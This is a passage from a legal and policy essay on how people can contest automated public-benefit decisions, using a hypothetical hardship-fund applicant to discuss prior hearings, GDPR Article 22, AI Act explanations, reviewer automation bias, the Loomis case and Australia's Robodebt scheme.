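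EU law has protected applicants more than the German courts have, which do not count a refusal as an encroachment. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university asked to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty, and the European Commission refused because a European company made an equivalent. The Court of Justice held that the university should have been able to put its case during the procedure. It added that such guarantees matter even more when the authority has discretion, because a court can then check little beyond how the authority reached its decision.

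Article 41 binds only the EU's institutions and bodies. National authorities have a similar duty under the general principles of EU law, but only when they apply EU law, and they would not normally be doing so when they run a locally funded hardship scheme.

English law is less strict about timing. In *Doody* (1993), a House of Lords case about prisoners serving life sentences, Lord Mustill said that fairness will often require a chance to make representations before a decision, after it, or both. An authority can also decide quickly and still leave the matter open, as in *Osborn*. Lord Reed treated the single-member panels' decisions on paper as provisional, so a prisoner who asked for an oral hearing was not appealing and did not have to show that the paper decision was wrong.

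Ms K's council could treat a score of 52 in the same way. It would write to her that it proposed to refuse her, explain why, and give her two weeks to reply. She would need to show only that there was something for an official to consider. If she had to appeal a final refusal instead, the council might expect her to find a mistake in it, and there is no mistake based on the eight fields.

### Review on request

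Data protection law mostly provides for review after the decision. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that lays down suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22(3) adds that the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

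Read literally, Article 22(3) gives these rights only where the decision rests on contract or consent. Public authorities can seldom use either. Sales notes that the contract ground will not generally apply to public functions, and that the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where one side is much more powerful, particularly a public authority. So an authority will usually need a law that authorises the automation, and Article 22 does not specify which safeguards that law must contain.

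In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after a German credit agency gave that person a poor score. The agency would not reveal how it weighted the data and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

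The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It said that where a law authorises automated decisions, the safeguards must include at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the result. An applicant to a public authority is therefore entitled to the same minimum safeguards as a bank's customer.

If a council in an EU country bought its scores from a company and its officials nearly always followed them, Ms K's score of 52 would probably count as a solely automated decision, even though an official had signed the letter. The council would then need a law authorising such decisions, however good its reviews were. *SCHUFA* gives less guidance on councils that calculate their own scores. In those cases, the main question would be whether the official's involvement was meaningful.

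The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 narrowed the UK's prohibition on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, explains that the prohibition now covers only decisions using special categories of data, such as medical records. For other data, an organisation may rely on any of the usual lawful grounds if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the automated decisions it has made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

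Article 22C helps Ms K because it applies whatever lawful ground the council relies on, so she does not need a court to extend it to public authorities. But data protection law no longer requires the council to find a statute that authorises the automation, although the rules on delegation may still require one. The stricter regime could still apply because of the field for benefits received, since a disability benefit may reveal something about the applicant's health. In ordinary cases, Article 22C does not require the council to hear Ms K before the software refuses her.

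As Sales points out, data protection law covers only information about individuals, so it offers no remedy to a company or charity. If software had refused British Oxygen its grants, the company would have had to rely on administrative law.

The EU is reconsidering Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop that change, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still worded Article 22 as a right. It also kept the Commission's clarification that a company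 may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would affect banks far more than hardship funds.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, and negotiations can begin only after that. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

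### Knowing what to answer

Lord Mustill reasoned in *Doody* that a person usually cannot make worthwhile representations without knowing what may count against them. Fairness will therefore often require the authority to disclose the gist of its case.

The teachers in *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017) knew their scores but could not check them. The Texas school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved, and it could dismiss those who scored badly. A private company calculated the scores using a statistical method that it treated as a trade secret. The district accepted that a score could be wrong, for instance because of a data entry mistake or faulty code. But it would not promptly correct one teacher's score, because this meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone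 else's scores.

A federal judge let the teachers proceed with their claim that this denied them due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A district must give a teacher facing dismissal its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them, and these teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge thought the company could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for such decisions. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

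Ms K needs less information than the teachers did. They wanted to check a calculation, while she accepts that eight correct answers produce a score of 52. She needs to know that the council considered only those eight answers, so that she can notice that none of them mentions her sister.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice held that neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she could express her view and contest the result. If the company that ran the check thought this would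 expose a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could mislead Ms K. If the council told her that she would have scored 60 with £90 less income a month, she might conclude that her income was the problem and that she had nothing to say about it. The explanation can only vary the fields that the software has, so it would never mention unpaid care. The council should therefore also list everything it took into account.

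It should do so without waiting for her to ask. An organisation usually has a month to answer a request for this information, by which time Ms K might have missed the deadline for challenging the refusal. If the reasons come with the proposed decision, she can use them straight away.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The person affected can ask the authority for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even where a human was meaningfully involved.

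Article 86 has gaps too. De Bellis notes that it would not cover software for detecting financial fraud, which the Act excludes from its high-risk list. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 86 would not cover a points table. People may not be able to use the right yet, either. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the reforms, amendments postponing deadlines in the AI Act have been in force since July. They delay the main rules on these high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification, so its start date is open to argument.

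### A longer form and a second automated decision

In 2023, Sales sketched a staged process with a longer form and a second automated review before any human involvement. He thought this might discourage people from taking up a disproportionate share of an authority's resources, while identifying the cases that really need attention.

The second automated round is useful if the longer form collects information that the software can use. Suppose it asks about unpaid care, and the council has decided that 20 hours of care a week adds ten points. Ms K then scores 62 and gets her money without waiting for an official. The council could have asked this on the first form, but most applicants would then have had to answer questions that made no difference to them.

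If the council has no rule for unpaid care, the software will return the same score of 52 however much Ms K writes. The council could avoid wasting her time by sending points like hers directly from the longer form to an official. Letting her skip the second round would also be legally safer, because Article 22C requires the council to enable her to obtain human intervention and does not make this conditional on a second automated attempt.

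Sales's process relies on effort to separate serious grievances from trivial ones. That works only if the people who persist are mostly those with good cases. Someone who spends most of the week looking after her sister may give up before someone with a weaker case and more free time. (How many people ask for a review at all is a later question.)

### What each order costs Ms K

Suppose Ms K asks the fund for £400 towards her rent and borrows that amount while she waits, which costs her £6 a week. She takes a week to answer a letter or fill in another form. Officials take two weeks to get to any case, and the software responds immediately. In each row of this table, Ms K eventually gets the money.

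| Order of steps | Ms K's time | Wait for payment | Cost of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She raises a flag on the first form | 30 minutes | 2 weeks | £12 |
| The council proposes to refuse her, gives reasons and hears her reply | 1 hour | 3 weeks | £18 |
| The software refuses her and she asks for a human review | 1 hour | 3 weeks | £18 |
| The software refuses her but pays after reading a longer form | 2 hours | 1 week | £6 |
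| The software refuses her twice and a human then takes over | 3 hours | 4 weeks | £24 |

Raising a flag on the first form is quick, but Ms K has to do it without knowing how the council will treat her answers. Waiting for provisional reasons takes another week and costs her £6. The council can offer both so that applicants who already know what is missing do not have to wait for the letter.

A hearing before the decision and a prompt review after it cost Ms K the same. She has no money from the fund in either case, and it makes no difference to her landlord whether the refusal is provisional. But the council may give new applications priority over reviews, and a prior hearing would then be better for her. If each review took a month, which is the usual time limit for requests under data protection law, Ms K would wait a little over five weeks and pay about £32 for her loan. She might also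 be less willing to challenge a final refusal than to answer a letter asking for her comments.

Whether the hearing comes before or after the decision matters more when an authority wants to take something away. If Ms K already received £100 a week and the council proposed to stop it, she would still be paid during the three weeks a prior hearing took. If the council stopped the payments immediately and reviewed the decision later, she would go without £300 while she argued her case, even if the council later repaid it.

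### Whether a later review makes up for a missing hearing

In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), New York had stopped people's welfare payments and offered them a full hearing afterwards. The US Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting for it. Six years later, in *Mathews v Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Those benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions relied largely on medical reports. A hardship fund looks more like the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, but both cases concerned people who were already receiving money, whereas Ms K is only applying for it.

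The Court of Justice took a similar approach to customs duties in *Kamino International Logistics* (2014). Dutch officials had demanded duty on imported garden pavilions without first hearing the companies concerned, though the companies could object afterwards. The Court held that a later objection was not enough unless the companies could have the demand suspended in the meantime. It also held that a court should annul a decision because there was no hearing only if a hearing could have changed the outcome.

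Suspending a demand for payment lets the company keep its money, but suspending a refusal would still leave Ms K without any. She would need an interim payment, which the council might struggle to recover if it refused her again. The requirement that the hearing could have changed the outcome is easier for her to meet, because no official has yet considered her strongest point. But that requirement gives little weight to Lord Reed's view that she has an interest in taking part even when she is likely to lose.

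English judges have disagreed about whether a fair appeal can cure an unfair first decision. In *Leary v National Union of Vehicle Builders* (1970), Mr Justice Megarry thought that as a rule it could not, because a person entitled to a fair decision and then a fair appeal would get only one fair hearing. In *Calvin v Carr* (1979), a case about a racehorse owner whom stewards had disqualified, the Privy Council rejected any general rule. It asked whether the process as a whole had reached a fair result by fair methods. The owner lost because the appeal committee had heard his case afresh.

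Under that approach, much depends on what the reviewer can do. De Bellis describes the Dutch objection procedure as a completely new decision, based on the facts at the time of the review. An official could then take Ms K's sister into account as if nobody had refused Ms K before. Spain requires people who want a tax decision reviewed to refer briefly to the facts and legal grounds, which is harder for someone who received no reasons. English judicial review is a poor substitute for either because, as Sales explains, the court does not ask whether the decision was wrong. It also usually looks only at the material the decision-maker had. If Ms K never had a chance to mention her sister, that material would not include the sister.

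Reviews can also correct individual decisions without correcting the system that produced them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme looked for overpaid welfare by assuming that people had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Many had not, and the government demanded money they did not owe. They could appeal, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, but kept using the method on other people until 2019. Sales reports that the government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people.

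A prior hearing would not necessarily have prevented this. The scheme wrote to people before raising debts and asked them to check their income, but many did not understand what would happen if they did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier. A hearing before the decision needs the same things as a good review, including clear reasons and an official who can change the result. Its main advantage is that a mistake does less harm if the authority finds it before acting.

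A prompt and complete review could therefore be an adequate substitute when the authority has refused a modest payment and can still make it. It is a worse one when the person loses their income while waiting, or when the fund may be empty by the time they win. (What reviewers actually do with a machine's earlier answer is the subject of the next section.)

### Designing decisions that people can contest

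Researchers use "contestability" to mean how far people can challenge a decision in practice. Almada (2019) argues in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* that developers should plan for human intervention from the start, instead of leaving it to a complaints office after the software is finished. For the hardship fund, this would mean recording which fields produced each score and letting the reviewer override it.

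*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier research to list features of systems that people can contest, including explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also recommends continued checks once the system is in use. The framework combines other people's proposals, so it does not show which features change the most decisions.

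Experiments have mainly measured whether people think a process is fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge imaginary loan decisions. Participants thought the procedure was fairer if the applicant could contest the decision, and felt better informed if the decision was explained. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight of the software made a difference. If that holds for public authorities, Ms K would care more about being able to answer the council than about having an official oversee the software.

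Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) found less benefit in a study of social media. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, they tested several ways for users to appeal against the removal of content. None of them made users think the system was fairer or more accountable than it was without an appeal. Users disputed the particular decision, but they also objected to the use of automation and to the platform's inconsistency. A reviewer who could only uphold or reverse one decision could not address those wider objections.

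Ms K's objection is partly of this kind, since she thinks the council should ask everyone about unpaid care. Her reviewer can pay her but may have no power to change the form. The council could record the reason for every successful challenge and have someone who can change the form read the list each month. If thirty carers had won their challenges in a year, the first page of the form should then ask about unpaid care.

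## What the human reviewer has to do

Suppose Ms K's application goes to an official called Mr D. He has her eight answers, a note about her sister, and a score of 52 that doesn't reflect the note. He can pay her, but he has to work out what the note changes, and the score may influence his judgment.

### What he sees, asks, changes and records

Mr D should see Ms K's note in her own words, the points she received for each answer, and the reason the software referred the case. He also needs to be able to ask her questions. She wrote that she looks after her sister for most of the week, but not what this costs her or how many more hours she could otherwise work. A phone call would probably settle both points. Since the payment is £400, he might ask to see some bus tickets, but a medical report would probably be too much to ask for.

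The reviewer must be able to correct an answer and to depart from the score. When making the decision, the reviewer should record what they found, whether it was relevant, and what difference it made because, as Sales notes, courts are reluctant to accept reasons that an authority produces afterwards.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out four conditions for human review. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, real freedom to disagree, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to protect the people affected. These conditions overlap with the usual legal tests of authority, competence and access to all the relevant data, but the need for fitting intentions is easy to forget. Staff on Australia's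 Robodebt scheme could override its debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set targets for volume.

A reviewer can also have formal authority to change a decision but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

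### One point or the whole case

The council could ask Mr D to decide only the flagged point, or to reconsider the whole application. The narrow task suits some flags, such as one that only corrects Ms K's savings figure.

Suppose the council asks Mr D only whether Ms K provides unpaid care for her sister. He answers yes, and the software keeps her other answers as they were, even though her caring changes what they mean. Her recorded income is £1,000 a month, but she spends £50 of it on bus fares to her sister's home and £40 on her sister's food, so she can't spend it all on her own costs. Her employment status is "part-time", which might suggest that she could earn more by working longer hours, but she can't. Unless Mr D may also reconsider her income and employment, he can't use what he has found out about her caring.

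A narrow review takes less time and gives the reviewer fewer chances to act on their own prejudices. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study of sentencing in which the defendant's race, age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice.

A full review can also turn up something that counts against the applicant. Ms K has nothing to lose, since the software would refuse her anyway, but someone who asked for £400 and was due to get £100 might keep quiet for fear of losing it. The council could promise that a flag will not reduce an award unless the review uncovers a false statement.

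For a hardship fund, the sensible default is to start with the flagged point and check which recorded answers it affects. If it affects any, Mr D should reconsider the whole case.

### Adding a human finding to a machine's score

Mr D now has to combine what he has learned with a score that didn't include it. Suppose the council's points table adds eight points for every £90 less in monthly income, and Ms K would earn £270 more a month if she didn't look after her sister. Her lost wages then already account for 24 of her 52 points, although the software has no record of why her wages are low.

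| What Mr D does | Score | What the score now includes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the score alone | 52 | Lost wages |
| Deducts the £90 she spends on her sister from her income | 60 | Lost wages and care costs |
| Adds ten points for the wages she loses by caring | 62 | Lost wages twice |
| Does both | 70 | Lost wages twice, and care costs |

The council pays anyone who scores at least 60 points, so Ms K is paid in each of the last three rows, but the double counting could change the result for other people. A carer with the same eight answers, whose sister lives next door and pays for her own food, would score 62 and be paid if Mr D gave her ten points for lost wages. Mr L, who has exactly as much money as she does, would score 52 and be refused.

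The council may want to favour carers over other people with the same income, perhaps because carers have less chance of earning more. That would be a policy choice, and Mr D could then add the ten points without counting anything twice. He would need to know that the council's policy allowed this, and he should record it as his reason for adding the points.

If the score comes from a learned model, Mr D may be unable to tell how much credit it already gives Ms K, because she may have accidentally received some for resembling carers in past cases. It would then be safer for him to decide from the facts and treat the score as background.

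Reviewers can also count evidence twice when the software agrees with them. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's, where λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If both are equally well informed, she should convert each opinion into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), multiply each by 1/(1 + λ), and add the results.

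Suppose Mr D reads the file and thinks the odds are three to one that refusal is right, and a learned model gives the same odds. If he and the model used separate evidence, λ would be 0 and the combined odds would be nine to one. If half the model's evidence were also his, the combined odds would be about 4.3 to one. If all of it were, the odds would stay at three to one, because the model would have added no new evidence. Mr D has read the same eight answers that the model used, so its agreement should make him only a little more confident, if at all.

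Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a doctor who counts certain test results twice because she doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects them. In their model, people who make this mistake sometimes decide better without seeing the recommendation, even if it is informative. Kong and colleagues find that a more capable AI can make these people less accurate, because it gives them more evidence to count twice.

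People may also give the software too little weight. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data gave little indication of how well they allowed for overlap between that evidence and what they already knew. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier study of radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and ignored this overlap. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

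These studies concern questions with a correct answer, and a decision about a discretionary payment may not have one. But Mr D can count low wages twice even if there is no single right answer in Ms K's case.

### How well people oversee software

Many laws assume that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information.

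Green concluded from the research available at the time that people could not reliably do what these policies required of them. One problem was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent judgement. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. But people also overrode good advice. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release.

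Green argues that officials may not supply what an algorithm leaves out, even though policymakers often expect them to. Studies suggest that people give more weight to the factors an algorithm highlights, so a reviewer who has just seen a score based on Mr D's income and debts may pay less attention to his sister, who is in neither field. Green recommends changing an algorithm that omits something essential or, if that is impossible, no longer using it.

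That advice is good for carers, now that the council knows about them, but it is less helpful for the next unforeseen circumstance unless the council gives up on automation altogether. Much of Green's evidence also concerns people trying to improve on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Mr D's task may be easier because he has a specific fact that the software never received. Green accepted that better training and design might improve oversight, but said that how much they could improve it was an open question.

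The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run an experiment on professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

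One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the people who decided alone, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation.

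The recommendations still affected who was chosen. People deciding alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI did not, and those advised by the generic AI were biased against women and Italians. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice, yet took on some of the bias despite being warned. Mr D needs a note telling him that the score omits unpaid care, but he may not make full use of it.

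HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, at first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to reflect the bias in the recommendations.

The European researchers also interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. These interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends such guidance and says that decision-makers should see data on their own performance. Useful guidance for Mr D would be more specific than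 "use your judgement". It might require him to depart from the score whenever it omits a relevant fact that would change the result.

### What agreement rates hide

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Judges in one American study reported in *Man and machine* followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the humans disagreed in the right cases, so an authority cannot check its reviewers just by counting how often they agree with the software.

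There is some evidence that human reviewers often don't intervene when an algorithm is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. However, *Man and machine* reports a study in which some of the judges did better than the algorithm.

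The kind of disagreement may matter too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied how radiologists used an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, in their ordinary work. Later scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they had diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not found than when they had rejected one that it had. This may be because a doctor who overrides a negative result has usually seen something specific, as Mr D has with Ms K's sister, but a scan is only loosely comparable to a hardship claim.

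The council should therefore look separately at cases in which an applicant raised a flag. If Mr D agreed with the software in 95% of all cases, most of them might have been easy. But if he agreed with it in 95% of the cases it referred because it had no rule, the council should read a few of those cases. Some flags will make no difference to the result, but it would be odd if almost none changed it.

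### Reading the note before the score

Having reviewers write down a decision before they see the software's answer can reduce automation bias. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which committing first made people less likely to over-rely on an AI, although they preferred designs that didn't require it. Mr D could read Ms K's note and answers, write down whether he would pay her, and only then open the score. If the score changed his mind, he would have to say why.

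Explaining the software's reasoning is a less certain remedy. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation may help Mr D see which eight answers produced the 52 points, but it could also make the result seem more complete than it is.

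Rule-based software may be especially persuasive. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's description of Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers. According to the register, the caseworker has the final say. The study calls this reassurance shaky, partly because caseworkers may think that such a tool simply "implements the law" and so cannot be biased. Mr D might likewise trust a points table because he can follow the arithmetic.

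Reviewers also lose concentration when mistakes are rare. Airport security systems deal with this by occasionally adding a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag, then showing the screener whether she spotted it. The council could do something similar with invented applications, such as one from a man whose score ignores the cost of visiting his child in hospital.

### The judge in *Loomis*

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) also raised the question of whether a human decision-maker can make up for a risk score that nobody can inspect. Prosecutors said Mr Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The tool's developer treated the weights used to calculate the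 scores as a trade secret.

The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Mr Loomis's history, his record under supervision, and the risk assessment. Mr Loomis argued that he could not challenge his risk score without knowing how the company had calculated it, and that the court's use of a prediction about groups denied him an individual sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Mr Loomis could check his answers to the 21 questions listed in the report, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. Future reports had to include warnings for judges that the weights were secret, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it might rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it needed regular monitoring and adjustment. A judge could not treat the score as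 the deciding factor, and had to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. Concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

Green thinks this reasoning is circular. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. If scores may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway, they are useless, because they can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

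The judge may also have counted the same arrests twice. He listed Mr Loomis's history and the risk assessment as separate reasons, and later said he had used the assessment to corroborate his findings, but the scores depended largely on criminal history.

A judge can compensate for the lack of individual treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances "to which the assessment is not sensitive". The situation with Ms K's sister fits that description. But having a judge did not solve the problem of secrecy, because he could not see the weights either. Mr D knows that the score leaves out unpaid care because he has the list of fields and the points for each. If a company kept those secret, he would have to guess whether he was adding something new or repeating something the score already included.

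### Explaining agreement

In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) worried that hearing officers in the United States who were impartial between human witnesses might still be biased towards a computer. To make them think harder about computer decisions, she wanted agencies to train them about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how far they had relied on a system, including which of its facts or legal findings they had used. She also wanted the system to keep an audit trail of the rules it applied.

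Citron cited studies in which training made people scrutinise software more, and having to explain their reliance on it made them less biased. Green later concluded from the evidence that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

Unlike Ferrari Zumbini's suggestion, Citron's rule imposes a requirement on officers who agree with the software. Some agencies instead require officers who disagree with it to get a supervisor's approval, which discourages careless overrides but also some justified ones.

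AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which was meant to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, revises it. The agency then investigates any discrepancy between the draft and the revised ruling. An investigation could reveal a fault in the software, but the prospect of one could also make a busy referee reluctant to disagree. The agency could reduce that pressure by also investigating a sample of the drafts that referees sign unchanged.

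If Mr D followed Citron's proposal, he might write: "I relied on the score for rent and debts. I did not rely on it for income, because Ms K spends £90 a month on her sister's food and her own fares." If he refused her, he would have to explain why that spending made no difference. Officials can paste in a standard sentence saying they considered everything, so the council should require the explanation to mention what the applicant wrote.

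### Turning one case into a rule

A challenge to one decision can reveal a fault that affects many others. For this reason, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) value challenges as a source of system improvements in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*. Citron argues that taking challenges seriously also makes economic sense, because once a programmer corrects a software fault, every later applicant benefits at almost no extra cost. Courts that weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, as in *Mathews v Eldridge*, tend to overlook this because they look at one type of hearing and assume that its cost will recur in every future case.

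Suppose it costs the council £6,000 to investigate how the form treats carers and then change it. That would not be worth spending for Ms K's £400 alone, but if the change prevented five wrong refusals of that size each month, people would receive an extra £24,000 in the first year.

Mr D decided only one application, so his decision should not automatically become a rule. Someone with authority over the fund's policy has to decide whether his reason applies to other applications. If he paid Ms K because she spends £90 a month on her sister, the same reason would apply to anyone with similar costs, and the council probably needs a rule. It probably doesn't need one if he paid her because of an unusual combination of problems that month.

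The new field should ask how much the applicant spends each month on caring for someone outside the household, and the software should deduct that amount from income. A box marked "I provide unpaid care" that adds ten points would repeat the double counting in every carer's case. Before using the new field, the council should test it on invented cases, as Citron recommends whenever a policy changes. One case might be a carer who has borrowed money for bus fares and entered the loan under debts, since the software could then count the fares twice.

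With a learned model, the council must also wait until it has enough cases in which officials recorded care costs. It should be cautious about training the model on decisions in which the reviewer saw the score first. If he tended to agree with the score, the model would partly be learning from its own earlier scores.

The open flag has to stay on the form, because a rule about care costs will not cover everyone. The council should also reconsider the carers it has already refused. It can find those who mentioned caring in a flag, but its records do not identify the others, so it would have to write to everyone it refused and ask whether they are carers.

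## Who flags, who stays silent, and what it costs

The council cannot identify the refused carers who never used the flag. Some applicants don't realise they have anything relevant to say, and others never see the question. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly an authority can treat such people when it takes their silence as an answer.

### How silence became a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of people involved in the scheme, the department invited people to rebut any inference that they had declared too little. If they failed to, it averaged their annual income across fortnights and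 demanded repayment of any benefit for which that average was too high.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide the annual total of A$13,000 by 26 and treat the student as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 without any work. A few payslips would correct the error, but if the student sent nothing, the resulting debt would stand.

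The department had matched such data for years, but an official used to open the file when there was a discrepancy. Officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most likely overpayments a year, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, required employers to supply details. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview from the public inquiry, explains that Robodebt left this work to the recipients. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

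In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the pilots. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

Many former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their online government account, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability or distress prevented others from replying. The department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

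Replying did not always help. The letter asked people to confirm what their employer had reported, and some did so because the annual figure was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then average that figure, and they had no chance to say when they had earned the money, which was what mattered.

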